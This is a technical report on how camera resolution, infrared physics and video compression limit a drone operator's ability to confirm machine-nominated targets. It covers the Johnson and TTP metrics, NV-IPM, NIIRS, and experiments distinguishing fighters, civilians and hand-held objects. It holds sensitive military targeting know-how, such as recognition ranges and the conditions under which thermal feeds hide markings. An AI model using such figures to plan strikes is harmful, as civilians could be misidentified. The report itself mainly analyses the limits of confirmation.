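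The ratio is only an average for cases where both methods work well. If it were constant, the two methods would always make the same predictions. In the haze example above, the ratio is 5.3 in clear air and 3.4 in haze.

Some older N50 values are also less useful because they don't correct for guesses. The traditional value for telling wheeled from tracked vehicles, for example, is one to two cycles. With only two possible answers, an observer can reach 50 percent by guessing, with no cycles, so that value is a poor guide to how much detail the task requires. Operators also choose between two answers when they accept or reject a nomination.

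Analysts have to find V50 by experiment or estimate it by comparison with a similar group, because there is no way to calculate it from the shapes of the vehicles. The value also depends on the type of image. For the same twelve vehicles, in the experiments with artificial noise, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs used 20.8 for thermal images and 28 for visible-light images, on the scale used in their appendix. Teaney, Reynolds and O'Connor later calculated new values from further recognition and identification experiments in *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (2007). The Army has since added values for people and for urban surroundings.

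The last two rows of the table differ only in the confusion set. The set of nine is the set of twelve without the M109 howitzer and the T-55 and T-62 tanks, each of which resembles a vehicle that remains. For the example camera, with 30 percent contrast and no loss in the air, removing these three increases the distance for 50 percent identification from about 5 to 5.8 kilometres. The predicted distance is 16 percent longer even though the camera and the T-72, which is in both sets, have not changed.

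Each of these distances is an average over all the vehicles in the set, so even they don't answer the question "At what range can I identify a T-72?" In the Gulf War case, telling a T-72 from an M60 would need one V50 and telling a T-72 from a T-62 would need another, and the table has neither. A usable question has the form "At what range can trained soldiers tell a T-72 from a T-62 through this camera, at this contrast, 90 percent of the time?"

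The choice of confusion set can make test results less relevant to confirmation. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs describe a model field test with eight vehicles available. They leave out a truck and a Humvee because these look too different from the other six, which are tracked, and show observers three views of each tracked vehicle at five distances. This suits a comparison of cameras, because a uniformly hard task gives cleaner data, but an operator confirming a strike may care most about the truck. A V50 measured with six armoured vehicles does not show how often someone would mistake a civilian lorry for one of them.

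### Other ways to rate a picture

The TTP metric predicts performance from a camera's specifications, but it came without a matching test for finished cameras. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, developed a test that can be used for this, called Triangle Orientation Discrimination (TOD). An observer looks through the camera at a triangle and must say whether it points up, down, left or right. The tester uses smaller or fainter triangles until the observer makes too many mistakes. Each answer is either right or wrong, whereas in a traditional bar test observers decide for themselves whether they can "just see" the bars, so a cautious person gets a worse result.

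The triangles can stand in for vehicles. Researchers ran them through the same simulated cameras that the Army had used for its twelve vehicles, and the results agreed well when the vehicle was 6.3 times as large as the smallest readable triangle. By this rule, a three-metre vehicle corresponds to a triangle of just under half a metre. The ratio comes from one set of vehicles, so a different confusion set would need a different ratio.

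European range models differ from the American one mainly in how they represent the observer. The Fraunhofer institute IOSB in Germany developed TRM4, a widely used model for thermal cameras. According to *A TRM4 component for the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM)* (2015), its calculations of blur and noise are almost identical to the US Army's, and only the model of human vision and the performance metric differ. Analysts using the two models could therefore calculate different ranges for the same camera. A joint European model, ECOMOS, is still in development. SPIE's *Infrared Imaging Systems* (2025), the proceedings of an April conference, lists a paper on the capabilities and release plan of its second version.

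Image analysts in intelligence work use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which runs from 0 to 9. They rate an image by the hardest task it would support. On the scale for visible light, an image at level 6 should let an analyst identify the spare tyre on a medium-sized truck, and one at level 8 should let them identify a hand-held anti-aircraft missile. Engineers can also estimate the rating from the pixel spacing on the ground, edge sharpness and noise. Halving the pixel spacing adds about one level if everything else stays the same.

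Video-NIIRS extends NIIRS to video, with tasks that involve following objects and recognising what they are doing. These tasks are closer to a confirming operator's work, since movement can reveal how someone is using a vehicle. Both scales are useful for stating requirements in terms a commander understands. But a rating does not give a probability of error, and it applies to a particular decision only if one of the scale's tasks resembles that decision.

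Security cameras have the simplest rule, which counts pixels per metre at the object's distance. The international standard is IEC 62676-4. Its second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), replaces six levels of detail with seven. The descriptions below follow *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2025), a guide from the camera manufacturer Axis. The distances are for a visible-light camera with the same pixel spacing as the example camera.

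| Level | Pixels per metre | What a viewer should be able to do | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | 20 | See whether an object is moving | 750 m |
| Outline | 40 | See its outline and direction of movement | 370 m |
| Discern | 80 | Tell people, vehicles and animals apart | 190 m |
| Perceive | 125 | Follow objects and movements, without personal characteristics | 120 m |
| Characterize | 250 | Describe a person's type, gait and behaviour, or a vehicle's type | 60 m |
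| Validate | 500 | Verify a known person or read a number plate | 30 m |
| Scrutinize | 1,500 | Establish identity with high certainty | 10 m |

At five kilometres the example camera provides only three pixels per metre, far below the lowest security level. Yet the TTP metric predicts that trained soldiers would identify half of the tanks at that distance if the contrast were good. The results differ mainly because the security levels are based on the number of pixels across a human face, which Axis takes to be 16 centimetres wide, and a tank is about twenty times as wide. The levels also have no stated probability, so their safety margin cannot be determined.

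The 2025 edition of IEC 62676-4 also changes what 250 pixels per metre means. Euro Security's *New release of IEC 62676-4* explains that the 2014 edition set "identify" at this density, on the assumption that a viewer can identify a person who fills the height of an old PAL television monitor. In the 2025 edition, that density is only enough to characterise a person, and identifying one takes six times as many pixels per metre. Both editions remain in use. In November 2025 the preset levels in Axis' planning software still followed the 2014 edition, so a data sheet that lists "identification" has to state which edition it follows.

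Pixel density has the Johnson count's weakness to a greater degree, because it ignores contrast, blur and noise altogether. Axis warns that a camera may meet the required density and still fail at the task because of the lighting, the lens or the compression. Axis adds that the levels apply to people viewing ordinary video, and that thermal cameras and image-analysis software need other definitions.

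### The Army's current model

The US Army now applies the TTP metric through a program called the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM). *Systematic Evaluation of the Night Vision Integrated Performance Model (NV-IPM)* (Somerville, 2023) describes the program's history and tests it on two example cameras. The Army released NV-IPM in May 2013 to replace four programs: one for thermal cameras, one for cameras that record reflected light, and two for image intensifiers. Designers in the United States and many other countries use it for the sensors of fighter jets, helicopters, combat vehicles and soldiers' sights.

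The program models the path of light or heat from the target through the air, the lens, the detectors, the electronics and the screen to the eye. The user can change any of these and see how the predicted range changes. The program can report the result as a TTP probability, a Johnson probability or a NIIRS rating, so readers of a technical report cannot tell from the program's name which method produced the figure.

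The metric is also used outside camera design. Hixson, Miller and Mazz (2017) report in *Current target acquisition methodology in force on force simulations* that the Army's combat simulations had moved to TTP-based calculations for all imaging sensors. In these simulations, a soldier's chance of recognising a tank now depends on the same kind of curve as the one above.

In 2023 Somerville still described NV-IPM as the most current of the Army's models. The 2025 proceedings of an SPIE conference on modelling and testing infrared cameras contain no paper with NV-IPM in its title. Somerville says the program needs to improve how it handles sharpening filters, clutter, and image processing by deep learning. The last two matter for confirmation because clutter makes a false nomination harder to spot and a growing number of cameras process the picture with neural networks before anyone sees it.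 NV-IPM's predicted probabilities are therefore most reliable for a conventional camera looking at a target that stands out from its background.

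## How much detail does it take to tell a fighter from a civilian?

An operator has to be much closer to judge what role a person plays than to identify a tank. With good contrast and clear air, the example camera would let trained soldiers identify half of a set of twelve military vehicles at about five kilometres. They would pick a walking person's role correctly from a list of nine half the time at about 1.8 kilometres. From a still picture of the same person, the distance falls below 500 metres.

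### Nine roles in a field

The figures for people are based on an experiment at the US Army's night-vision laboratory, which Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues describe in *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments* (2010). The US Marine Corps defined the roles, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Role | What the actor carried |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | US soldier | M4 rifle or AT-4 anti-tank launcher |
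| Friendly | US Marine | M16 rifle or AT-4 anti-tank launcher |
| Friendly | Eastern European or Asian soldier | AK-47 rifle or rocket-propelled grenade launcher |
| Combatant | Urban insurgent, rural insurgent or hostile militiaman | AK-47 rifle or rocket-propelled grenade launcher |
| Non-combatant | Local inhabitant | Broom or walking stick |
| Non-combatant | Contract labourer | Shovel or stack of pipes |
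| Non-combatant | Reporter | Microphone boom or shoulder camera |

The actors held many of the harmless props the same way they held weapons. They carried launchers, pipes and television cameras on the shoulder, and held rifles, brooms and shovels in front of the body. Clothing gave further clues, though some were ambiguous. For example, the urban insurgents mixed Western clothes with pieces of military uniform, and some of the reporters wore body armour.

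Seven men of average build took turns playing the roles so that observers could not learn to link a role with a particular man. Each walked around a small square, about two paces to a side, showing his front, back and both sides within ten seconds. Five cameras placed close together filmed him by day and by night on a grassy field in Maryland. They were two thermal cameras, a short-wave infrared camera, a black-and-white visible-light camera and an image intensifier.

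The researchers then blurred the pictures by computer, in six to eleven steps depending on the camera. Most of the observers were active-duty military personnel. After a briefing, they had to name the role correctly in at least 95 percent of the practice clips, which showed a different actor. In the test, they saw one person at a time and had to choose one of the nine roles, with no time limit. Each clip played once. A second version used still images from the front or the left side, which stayed on the screen until the observer answered.

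The table gives the resulting V50 values. The numbers in parentheses use a revised measure of contrast, where that changed the result.

| Camera | Clip, day | Clip, night | Still, day | Still, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-wave infrared | 16 | 24 (18) | 63 | 56 (42) |
| Mid-wave infrared | 17 (15) | 23 (16) | not tested | not tested |
| Short-wave infrared | 11 | 13 | 52 (50) | 50 (46) |
| Visible light | 12 (10) | not used | not tested | not used |
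| Image intensifier | not used | 11 | not used | not tested |

An observer at V50 names the right role in about 51 percent of trials, including the effects of guesses and careless errors, compared with 11 percent for blind guessing.

Much of the two thermal cameras' apparently worse performance at night may come from the calculation. People contrasted more with the background at night, and the TTP metric rises with that contrast. A bright body on dark grass is easy to see, but the rifle in front of it is no easier to tell from a broom. The revised measure limits the effect of the extra contrast, which brings the night values close to the daytime ones. In preliminary results, Boettcher and colleagues also found that reducing the contrast of the long-wave night images by almost half did not change the observers' scores.

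An analyst converts a V50 into a distance by multiplying the camera's TTP value by the target's size and dividing by V50. With 30 percent contrast and no loss in the air, the example camera's TTP value is about 39 cycles per milliradian. In the experiment, a person's size was set at 0.75 metres, compared with three metres for the vehicle. If the example camera worked in long-wave infrared, the daytime distance would be 39 × 0.75 / 16, or 1.8 kilometres, for a clip and 39 × 0.75 / 63, or about 460 metres, for a still.

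At those distances, observers have an even chance of being right. To be right in about four cases out of five, they need V to be 2.75 times V50, which shortens the distances to roughly 660 metres for the clip and 170 metres for the still.

### What the scores leave open

The V50 values measure how hard it is to name one of nine roles, which is usually not the question a confirming operator has to answer. Mistaking an urban insurgent for a rural one counted the same as mistaking a reporter for an insurgent. Sorting people into the three groups should be easier than naming their roles, so an operator who only needs the group might manage with a poorer picture. But a single V50 for each camera does not show how often observers made dangerous mistakes, such as taking a reporter for an insurgent.

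The experiment's casting also made the object in each person's hands unusually informative. Every combatant carried a rifle or a launcher and every civilian carried a tool, so anyone who could make out the object could tell those two groups apart by it alone. The weapon did not distinguish combatants from friends, however, because the Eastern European or Asian soldier carried the same AK-47 or grenade launcher as the insurgents.

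In other respects the task was easier than an operator's. Only one person was in view, on open grass, and the observers knew he had to be one of the nine. An operator may see several people partly hidden by walls or trees, and the right answer may be a role that is not on the list. A drone's camera also views people from above, whereas the actors showed their four sides. From a steep angle, the operator sees mostly heads and shoulders.

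The computer-generated blur was also steady, while turbulent air distorts a real picture differently from one moment to the next. The effect is worst for small details seen along a path close to warm ground. *System Engineering Approach to Mitigate Effects of Atmospheric Turbulence* (Hall, 2026) develops a way to reduce this distortion in real time for cameras that look horizontally across the ground. Boettcher and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well their values would predict performance in other environments, and they planned to check them against field data.

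### Why stills are so much harder

For the same camera and time of day, the V50 for a still was between 2.3 and 4.7 times the V50 for a clip. An operator with only a still would therefore need roughly two to five times as much resolved detail, so the same camera would have to be at roughly a half to a fifth of the distance.

The clips had at least two advantages over the stills, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The clips showed the person from every side, so a launcher that pointed straight at the camera one moment was visible from the side the next. They also showed movement, and a man may walk differently carrying a stack of pipes on his shoulder than carrying a camera. The observers had also qualified on clips, so the stills may have been less familiar.

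Motion can also help by letting a camera sample the scene more finely. When an image drifts slowly across the camera's detectors, each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, and a viewer can combine the samples. Bijl, Beintema and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness assessment of signal processing in the presence of smear*, studied this at TNO with an uncooled thermal camera and small triangles that observers had to read. In an earlier experiment they cite, a drift of up to a quarter of a pixel per frame let observers read triangles about a third smaller than in a static picture. At half a pixel per frame the gain had almost disappeared, because this type of detector reacts slowly and smears the image. In the Army's experiment, the added blur was many pixels wide, so finer sampling probably helped little.

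A man walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second, 360 metres from the example camera, crosses about 58 pixels per second, which is more than one pixel per frame at 50 frames per second. If the camera had the same slow detectors, that would be fast enough for smear to cancel the benefit. Turning the camera to follow him would solve the problem.

Because clips are easier to interpret than still frames, an investigator who studies single frames from a strike video has less information than the operator had, and may wrongly conclude that nobody could have recognised a camera or a rifle. An investigator may also overestimate what the operator could recognise. If the person sat still with his back to the aircraft, ten minutes of video showed the operator little more than a still picture would have.

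### A rifle or a shovel?

Several laboratories have tested how well people identify handheld objects, separately from the person holding them. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects*, used twelve objects normally held in one hand, ranging from harmless to potentially lethal. They recorded each from twelve directions in visible light and in two infrared bands. In one experiment they blurred the images in steps to find N50 and V50. In another they also reduced the number of pixels to imitate distance, and compared the scores with the ranges that the Army's models predicted from those values. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery versus 3D*, also used twelve objects, including a mobile phone and a hand grenade.

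*Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (Adomeit, 2012), a German study, gives criteria that an engineer can apply directly. The only military standard target for comparing thermal cameras was based on the front of a battle tank, which is a poor guide to identifying people in a conflict where the fighters wear no uniform. Adomeit recorded a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest, one at a time, at four distances. Seventeen observers then tried to name each object, with no time limit. From their answers and measurements of the camera, Adomeit derived a standard object 0.24 metres in size with a temperature difference of one degree.

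The table shows what the criteria mean for the example camera if they stand for 50 percent success, as such criteria usually do.

| Task | Line pairs across 0.24 m | Pixels | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: is the person carrying anything? | 2.5 | 5 | 720 m |
| Recognition: is it civilian equipment or a long-, medium- or short-range weapon? | 3.5 | 7 | 510 m |
| Identification: is it an AK-47, a G36, an axe, a shovel? | 5 | 10 | 360 m |

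By the Johnson criteria, the same camera could identify a three-metre vehicle half the time at 3.7 kilometres, about ten times as far. Both distances are upper limits set by the pixel count.

The three tasks also differ much less in the detail they require than they do for vehicles. According to the later Johnson values, an operator who can barely see a vehicle has to get eight times closer to identify it. Naming an object that someone is carrying requires getting only twice as close as barely seeing that they are carrying something. This is a strong argument for taking a closer look before deciding, if the aircraft can approach safely.

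Observers can do better than a simple model predicts, so 360 metres is not a hard limit. *Target acquisition*, a NATO report on observer trials, found that, on average, people recognised targets in the field at 1.8 times the distance predicted by a computer model called TARGAC. The TTP metric also gives a longer distance than the pixel count. Bijl and colleagues calculated a V50 of 12.1 for objects that people hold in both hands, with a size of 0.255 metres. With 30 percent contrast and clear air, the example camera would reach that value at about 800 metres. The two studies used different objects and methods, so a planner should treat the distance for naming a hand-held object as somewhere in the hundreds of metres and test the camera in question.

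Adomeit calls the values preliminary and says that they need refining for other viewing angles, ways of carrying the object, and movement. In *Target acquisition performance*, Beintema, Bijl and colleagues (2008) recorded military and civilian objects held in both hands and asked observers to name them and say whether they were a threat. The camera's viewing angle had a strong effect. Using these results, Bijl and colleagues found that the object had to appear about 43 percent larger, averaged over five viewing angles, than when seen at 45 degrees. A rifle pointing at the camera shows little more than its muzzle, and the person's body can hide a rifle completely.

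### Ambulances, police cars and pickups

The details that matter on a civilian vehicle can be as small as those on a hand-held object. In *Urban vehicle cycle criteria for identification*, Devitt, Hixson and colleagues (2005) noted that a police vehicle might call for a different response than a civilian or tactical one. They recorded twelve vehicles common in towns, including an ambulance, a police sedan, a pickup truck and a Humvee, from twelve directions with mid-wave and long-wave infrared cameras. Observers then identified the vehicles in blurred images, and the researchers measured a new N50 and V50 for this confusion set.

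Some of these vehicles differ in their overall shape. A pickup has an open bed, and telling a sedan from a station wagon is one of the tasks that Somerville lists for images at NIIRS level 6. A police sedan, however, has the same body as an ordinary one and differs in its paint, its lettering and perhaps a bar of lights on the roof. If the light bar is 15 centimetres high, it spans one pixel in height on the example camera at 2.2 kilometres and less than half a pixel at five. An average V50 for the whole set can look reassuring even when operators cannot make the one distinction that protects the police officers.

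### What infrared does not show

Paint and lettering may not show up in a thermal image, even at close range. A surface's brightness in the image depends on its temperature and its emissivity, which is how much heat radiation it gives off compared with a perfect emitter. Red and white paint reflect visible light very differently, but many ordinary paints behave much alike in the thermal bands, so a red cross on a white roof can disappear if both are equally warm. As Somerville explains, an opaque object's emissivity and infrared reflectivity add up to one. Bare metal foil gives off little heat of its own and reflects the cold sky, so it stands out, and armies use panels with this property to mark their own vehicles.

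Sunlight can make a painted marking visible on a thermal feed for a while, because dark paint warms up faster than light paint, but the marking may fade after sunset. An operator who sees no red cross on the feed therefore has very little evidence about whether the vehicle carries one.

A thermal camera may not show printed words on a vest, such as "PRESS", or the colour and pattern of clothing. A camouflage jacket and a plain one can look alike, so the operator has to rely on shapes such as helmets, pouches and body armour. Window glass also blocks long-wave infrared, so a long-wave camera shows the warm or cool surface of a windscreen and not the people behind it.

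The Army's results fit this pattern. Observers needed a V50 of 11 to 13 for clips from the short-wave, visible and intensified cameras, and 16 or more for the thermal ones before the contrast adjustment. But the comparison understates what a good daylight camera can offer, because the visible camera did not record colour.

Night imagery can also be good enough to show that something is a person or a vehicle, but inadequate for identifying it as a reporter or an ambulance. *Perceptual Ability with Real-World Nighttime Scenes* compared intensified images, thermal images and a combination of both in artificial colours. People could use the images to sort what they saw into broad categories, but how well they told apart members of the same category depended on the type of image. They did best overall with the coloured combination.

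### Recognising a particular person

Sometimes the machine nominates a specific person, such as a named commander, and the operator must decide whether the figure on the screen is that person. A face is a much smaller target than a body. The Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *VQiPS Target Size*, part of a US government guide to video for public safety, uses vehicle identification as its example of a large target and face recognition as its example of a small one.

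At 360 metres, the example camera puts enough pixels on a hand-held object to give an operator an even chance of naming it, but a face 16 centimetres wide spans fewer than seven pixels. At 1.8 kilometres, the face spans just over one. The security-camera standard specifies 80 pixels across a face to verify a known person, which this camera would provide only within about 30 metres.

People can sometimes recognise friends in very poor video because they already know them, so this does not show that such standards are too strict. The psychologist Mike Burton and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity in 1999 with footage from an ordinary security camera. Viewers who knew the people in the footage identified them very well, while viewers who did not know them performed very poorly. Police officers with experience in forensic identification did no better than other strangers. When the researchers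 hid parts of the picture from viewers who knew the people, hiding the body or gait made little difference, but hiding the head sharply reduced recognition.

An operator normally doesn't know the target personally and sees a face at most a few pixels wide, both of which make recognition harder. If the operator still reports that the man on the screen is the commander, the identification almost certainly comes from something else, such as a phone signal or the house he left that morning. The picture may then help the operator keep track of him, as long as he does not pass out of view or mix with a crowd.

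### How the surroundings change what people see

When a shape is too blurred to identify, people use its surroundings to decide what it is, usually without noticing. Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba published a demonstration of this in 2007. Viewers see a car on the road in one blurred street scene and a pedestrian in another, but both are the same blob, turned by 90 degrees in one of the scenes. Viewers do not feel that they are guessing, because the blob looks like a pedestrian to them.

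This habit usually works in daily life, since upright shapes on pavements are usually pedestrians. It may partly explain why observers in the field sometimes outperform the models. *Target acquisition* reports that performance in the trials depended considerably on the target's structure, the local terrain and cognitive factors, none of which TARGAC includes.

An invented example shows how strongly context can outweigh the picture. Suppose a rifle is twice as likely as a tool to appear as a particular long blur. In a trench where 80 percent of people carry rifles and the rest carry tools, the chance that the blur is a rifle is (2 × 0.80) / (2 × 0.80 + 0.20), or 89 percent. On farmland where only 5 percent carry rifles, the chance for the same image is (2 × 0.05) / (2 × 0.05 + 0.95), or about 10 percent.

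Using context in this way is sound if the operator knows roughly how common rifles are in that place. But the nomination is also context. A box around a man with the words "armed person" can make an ambiguous stick look like a rifle, and the operator may then sincerely report having seen one. In the nine-role experiment, Boettcher and colleagues made the backgrounds alike so that observers would judge the person and not the scene. The V50 values therefore reflect what observers can tell from the picture, without help or harm from context.

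One way to test how much an operator's answer depends on the picture is to show the same few seconds of video to someone who does not know what the software proposed. If that person cannot tell what the man in the video is holding, the operator's certainty probably came from something other than the picture.

### What more pixels can settle

With a sharper picture, an operator can tell whether an object is a rifle, whether a man is wearing body armour and, in visible light, whether his vest is marked "PRESS". A given camera can resolve each of these physical details only within a certain distance.

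Whether the man with the rifle is a lawful target depends partly on what he does and which side he belongs to. In the experiment, costume and props defined each actor's role, so an actor in black with an AK-47 was a militiaman. Outside the laboratory, the same rifle may belong to a police officer, a shopkeeper guarding his stock or a soldier of an allied army. Adomeit treats a carried weapon as only one clue to who is friend and who is foe. Civilians lose the protection of Article 51 if they take a direct part in hostilities, but owning a gun does not in itself amount to that.

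A man who directs mortar fire by phone may be taking a direct part in the fighting, but even a perfect image would show only that he is making a call.

Watching for longer often helps an operator more than a sharper picture does. An operator who sees an armed man join others firing from a wall has strong evidence that he is a fighter. Six seconds of video of the same man crossing a courtyard would leave that largely unclear, even if the picture were sharp enough to show the make of his rifle.

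## What does video compression remove before the operator sees it?

A drone's camera produces far more data than its link can carry, so an encoder on the aircraft discards most of it. Faint detail disappears first, especially on small moving objects. A vehicle can therefore cover enough pixels in the camera's original image for an operator to identify it, yet appear on the operator's screen as a smooth grey patch.

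### The data budget

A 1280 by 720 picture, the smallest common high-definition format, contains 921,600 pixels, so video at 30 frames per second has 27.6 million pixels per second. If the link carries 2 megabits per second (Mb/s), the encoder can use an average of 2 / 27.6, or about 0.07 bits, per pixel. A colour pixel starts with 24 bits, eight each for red, green and blue. Encoders usually halve this by storing colour more coarsely than brightness, but they must still compress the remaining 12 bits by a factor of 166.

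Lossless compression can't come close to that. It typically reduces the data only by a factor of two or three, according to *Image Compression* (2023), a study by the Range Commanders Council, an organisation of US military test ranges. The average viewer can't tell a picture compressed at 10:1 from the original, but ratios above 100:1 are very common in streaming. The Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012) describes the quality to expect at several ratios. The table applies those ratios to the format above.

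| Compression ratio | Bit rate | Bits per pixel | Quality or use, according to the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 | 33 Mb/s | 1.2 | Visually lossless |
| 30:1 | 11 Mb/s | 0.4 | High quality |
| 90:1 | 3.7 Mb/s | 0.13 | Moderate quality |
| 120:1 | 2.8 Mb/s | 0.10 | Presentation and general awareness of the situation |
| 166:1 | 2 Mb/s | 0.07 | Not listed |

For live video that a person uses to control something, the guide recommends compression ratios between 20:1 and 40:1. In this format, that requires at least 8 Mb/s, four times what the example link carries.

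Seen from the side at five kilometres with the example camera's pixel spacing, a vehicle 4.5 metres long and 2 metres high covers about 80 pixels. If the encoder divided the 2 Mb/s evenly across the image, the vehicle would get less than six bits per frame, fewer than the eight a computer needs to store one letter of text. Encoders divide bits unevenly, so the vehicle may get more than this or none.

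### How an encoder works

Most video encoders follow the same basic steps. The most widely used standard is H.264, which came after MPEG-2 and before H.265.

The encoder first separates brightness from colour. In the usual format, each group of four pixels keeps four brightness values but shares one set of colour values. People rarely notice, because the eye is less sensitive to fine detail in colour than in brightness. But a red marking one pixel wide blends with the colour of its neighbours, which can make a red cross harder to recognise.

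Thermal video, which has no colour, often loses shades. Infrared cameras on the test ranges record 14 bits per pixel, or 16,384 levels, but most commercial encoders accept only 8 bits, or 256 levels. If the software maps the whole range evenly, each shade on the screen represents 64 of the camera's levels.

The encoder then cuts the picture into small blocks, often eight by eight pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine. For a single row of eight pixels, the amount of pattern k, with k from 1 to 7, is:

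amount(k) = ½ × Σ brightness(n) × cos((2n + 1)kπ / 16), summed over the pixels n = 0 to 7

An eighth value records the average brightness. This step loses nothing, because the eight values are enough to rebuild the row exactly.

The loss comes next, when the encoder divides each amount by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Amounts smaller than half a step become zero, and zeros take almost no data to send. The table shows the effect on three invented rows with a background brightness of 100 and a step size of 10.

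| Object in the row | Largest pattern amount | Patterns left after rounding | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 6 levels brighter | 2.9 | 0 of 7 | Even grey |
| Four neighbouring pixels at one end, 6 levels brighter | 7.7 | 1 of 7 | A gentle slope with no edge |
| One pixel, 60 levels brighter | 29 | 7 of 7 | A bright spot, almost unchanged |

The small, faint object disappears. A larger object that is equally faint leaves a trace without a recognisable outline, and a small, bright one survives. The encoder increases the step size when the bit rate is too low for the scene. At a step of 40, the single pixel would have to differ from its background by about 41 levels to leave any trace. Real encoders apply the same method in two directions at once, so the exact thresholds differ.

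### Prediction from earlier frames

The largest savings come from the similarity between consecutive frames. For each block, the encoder searches earlier frames for a similar patch. It then sends only the patch's position and the difference between the two, which it transforms and rounds as before. If the difference rounds to zero, the decoder copies the old patch.

Sending only the differences between frames works very well for a parked car on an empty road. A man walking at 1.4 metres per second, five kilometres from the example camera, moves one pixel about every seven frames. The difference between two frames is so small that it may round to zero, and the decoder then keeps showing him where he was until the difference builds up enough for him to jump to a new position. If he is only slightly warmer than the ground, the difference may never get large enough, and he can smear into the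 background or disappear.

Key frames limit how long such errors last, because each is compressed without reference to other frames and the decoder can start afresh from it. They take much more data than predicted frames. Encoders can also predict a frame from later ones, which saves still more data but delays the video, and the 2012 guide advises against it for live use.

All parts of the picture share a limited number of bits. According to the guide, grass, bushes, trees and waves take many bits to encode because they contain a lot of fine detail. A man in a ploughed field may therefore look worse than the same man on a concrete runway at the same distance and bit rate. When the camera pans or shakes, more of the picture changes and prediction saves fewer bits.

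Noise also uses many bits, because it changes randomly from frame to frame and the encoder cannot predict it. When an operator turns up the gain to see a cold tank, the amplified noise takes up bits that could have encoded the tank. The Range Commanders Council suggests putting a noisy camera slightly out of focus, or narrowing its aperture, to make the video easier to encode. This is reasonable when noise is the main problem, but the blur also removes detail that an operator may need for identification.

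### What happens when data goes missing

Prediction also spreads the damage from lost data, because when part of a frame does not arrive, every later frame that copies from that part is damaged too. *Using the h.264 standard might not be the best idea*, a trade article in Military Aerospace, contrasts this with video that has no prediction between frames, where a lost piece spoils a line or a group of pixels for a single frame.

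With a key frame every 33 frames, the damage can last just over a second at 30 frames per second. The 2012 guide recommends only four to six predicted frames between key frames for live video, which cuts that time to about a quarter of a second but leaves fewer bits for everything else.

Torn or smeared blocks at least show the operator that something is wrong, but a decoder that fills in missing parts of the image from an earlier frame can produce a clean picture that is out of date. For example, it may show an empty doorway after someone has stepped into it.

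### How many bits an observer needs

The US Army studied this question while developing a small remotely piloted aircraft. In *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System*, Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius (1980) simulated the video link at Hughes Aircraft with a compression unit built for the programme. The picture had 256 by 262 pixels at 7.5 frames per second, which required 3.02 Mb/s at the full 6 bits per pixel. The unit could reduce this to 3.2, 1.6, 0.8 or 0.4 bits per pixel.

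The researchers photographed model vehicles and inserted them into aerial photographs of New York State. Of twelve Hughes employees with experience of such pictures, six looked for single vehicles and six for groups of ten. The picture zoomed in over 15 steps, so that the vehicle's height grew from 3 to 48 television lines. At each step, the observers said whether they saw a target and, once they had found it, whether it was a tank, an armoured personnel carrier, a self-propelled gun, a truck or a jeep.

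| Bits per pixel | Lines needed for detection | Lines needed for recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6.0 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

At 0.4 bits per pixel, observers needed 2.4 times as many lines to recognise a vehicle, so the aircraft would have had to fly closer, to about 40 percent of the original distance. The averages combine very different results for single vehicles and groups. Observers detected groups of ten with just over three lines at every level of compression, but at 0.4 bits they found only 76 percent of the single vehicles. Agin and colleagues concluded that the Army could compress the video to about 2 bits per pixel without appreciable loss. *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, a conference abstract of the study, reports that recognition suffered at 0.8 bits and detection only at 0.4.

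Six other observers saw only a window 58 feet (18 metres) wide around each vehicle, a task closer to confirming a spot that has already been marked. They detected every vehicle at the first zoom step, but recognition still became harder as compression increased. A box around the target therefore saves the operator from searching but doesn't restore the detail needed to judge what is inside it.

"No appreciable loss" here means that any loss was too small to detect with the experiment's few observers. Haze that cut the vehicles' contrast from 70 to 18 percent also had no statistically reliable effect, which surprised the researchers because earlier studies had found a strong one.

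The 1980 recommendation of 2 bits per pixel does not carry over to modern encoders, because the 1980 unit compressed each frame separately, while a modern encoder can build up a picture over many frames. If nothing in the scene moves, a 2 Mb/s link delivers about 2.2 bits per pixel of a 1280 by 720 picture each second, slightly more than the 1980 recommendation for a single frame. Modern encoders also get more out of each bit. But when everything moves, the encoder must describe a largely new picture in every frame with only 0.07 bits per pixel. The same link can therefore be adequate for a parked truck seen from a steady camera and poor for a man running through scrub. The 1980 test could not show this difference because it used still photographs.

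### Naming an object in H.264 video

Two tests for the US Department of Homeland Security used video closer to that of present feeds. In *Video Quality Tests for Object Recognition Applications* (2010), 37 people with experience in public safety watched short clips, each showing a gun, an electroshock weapon, a radio, a mug, a drink can, a torch or a mobile phone. The object lay on a pedestal or was held by someone walking past. The viewers saw each clip once and had to choose which of the seven objects it showed. The researchers compressed the clips with H.264 at several bit rates and in two picture sizes.

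The table gives the percentage of correct answers, corrected for guessing, for the larger picture (640 by 480 pixels, the same as the example camera's). "Near" and "far" refer to the camera's distance.

| Scene | 128 kb/s (0.014 bits per pixel) | 512 kb/s (0.056) | 1,536 kb/s (0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, still, daylight | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Near, carried, daylight | 91 | 98 | 98 |
| Far, still, daylight | 81 | 91 | 93 |
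| Far, carried, daylight | 65 | 83 | 82 |
| Near, carried, dim light | 46 | 82 | 89 |
| Near, carried, almost dark | 22 | 53 | 55 |

Heavy compression did almost no harm when the object was large, still and well lit. It did more harm when the object was small, moving or poorly lit, especially when movement and poor light were combined.

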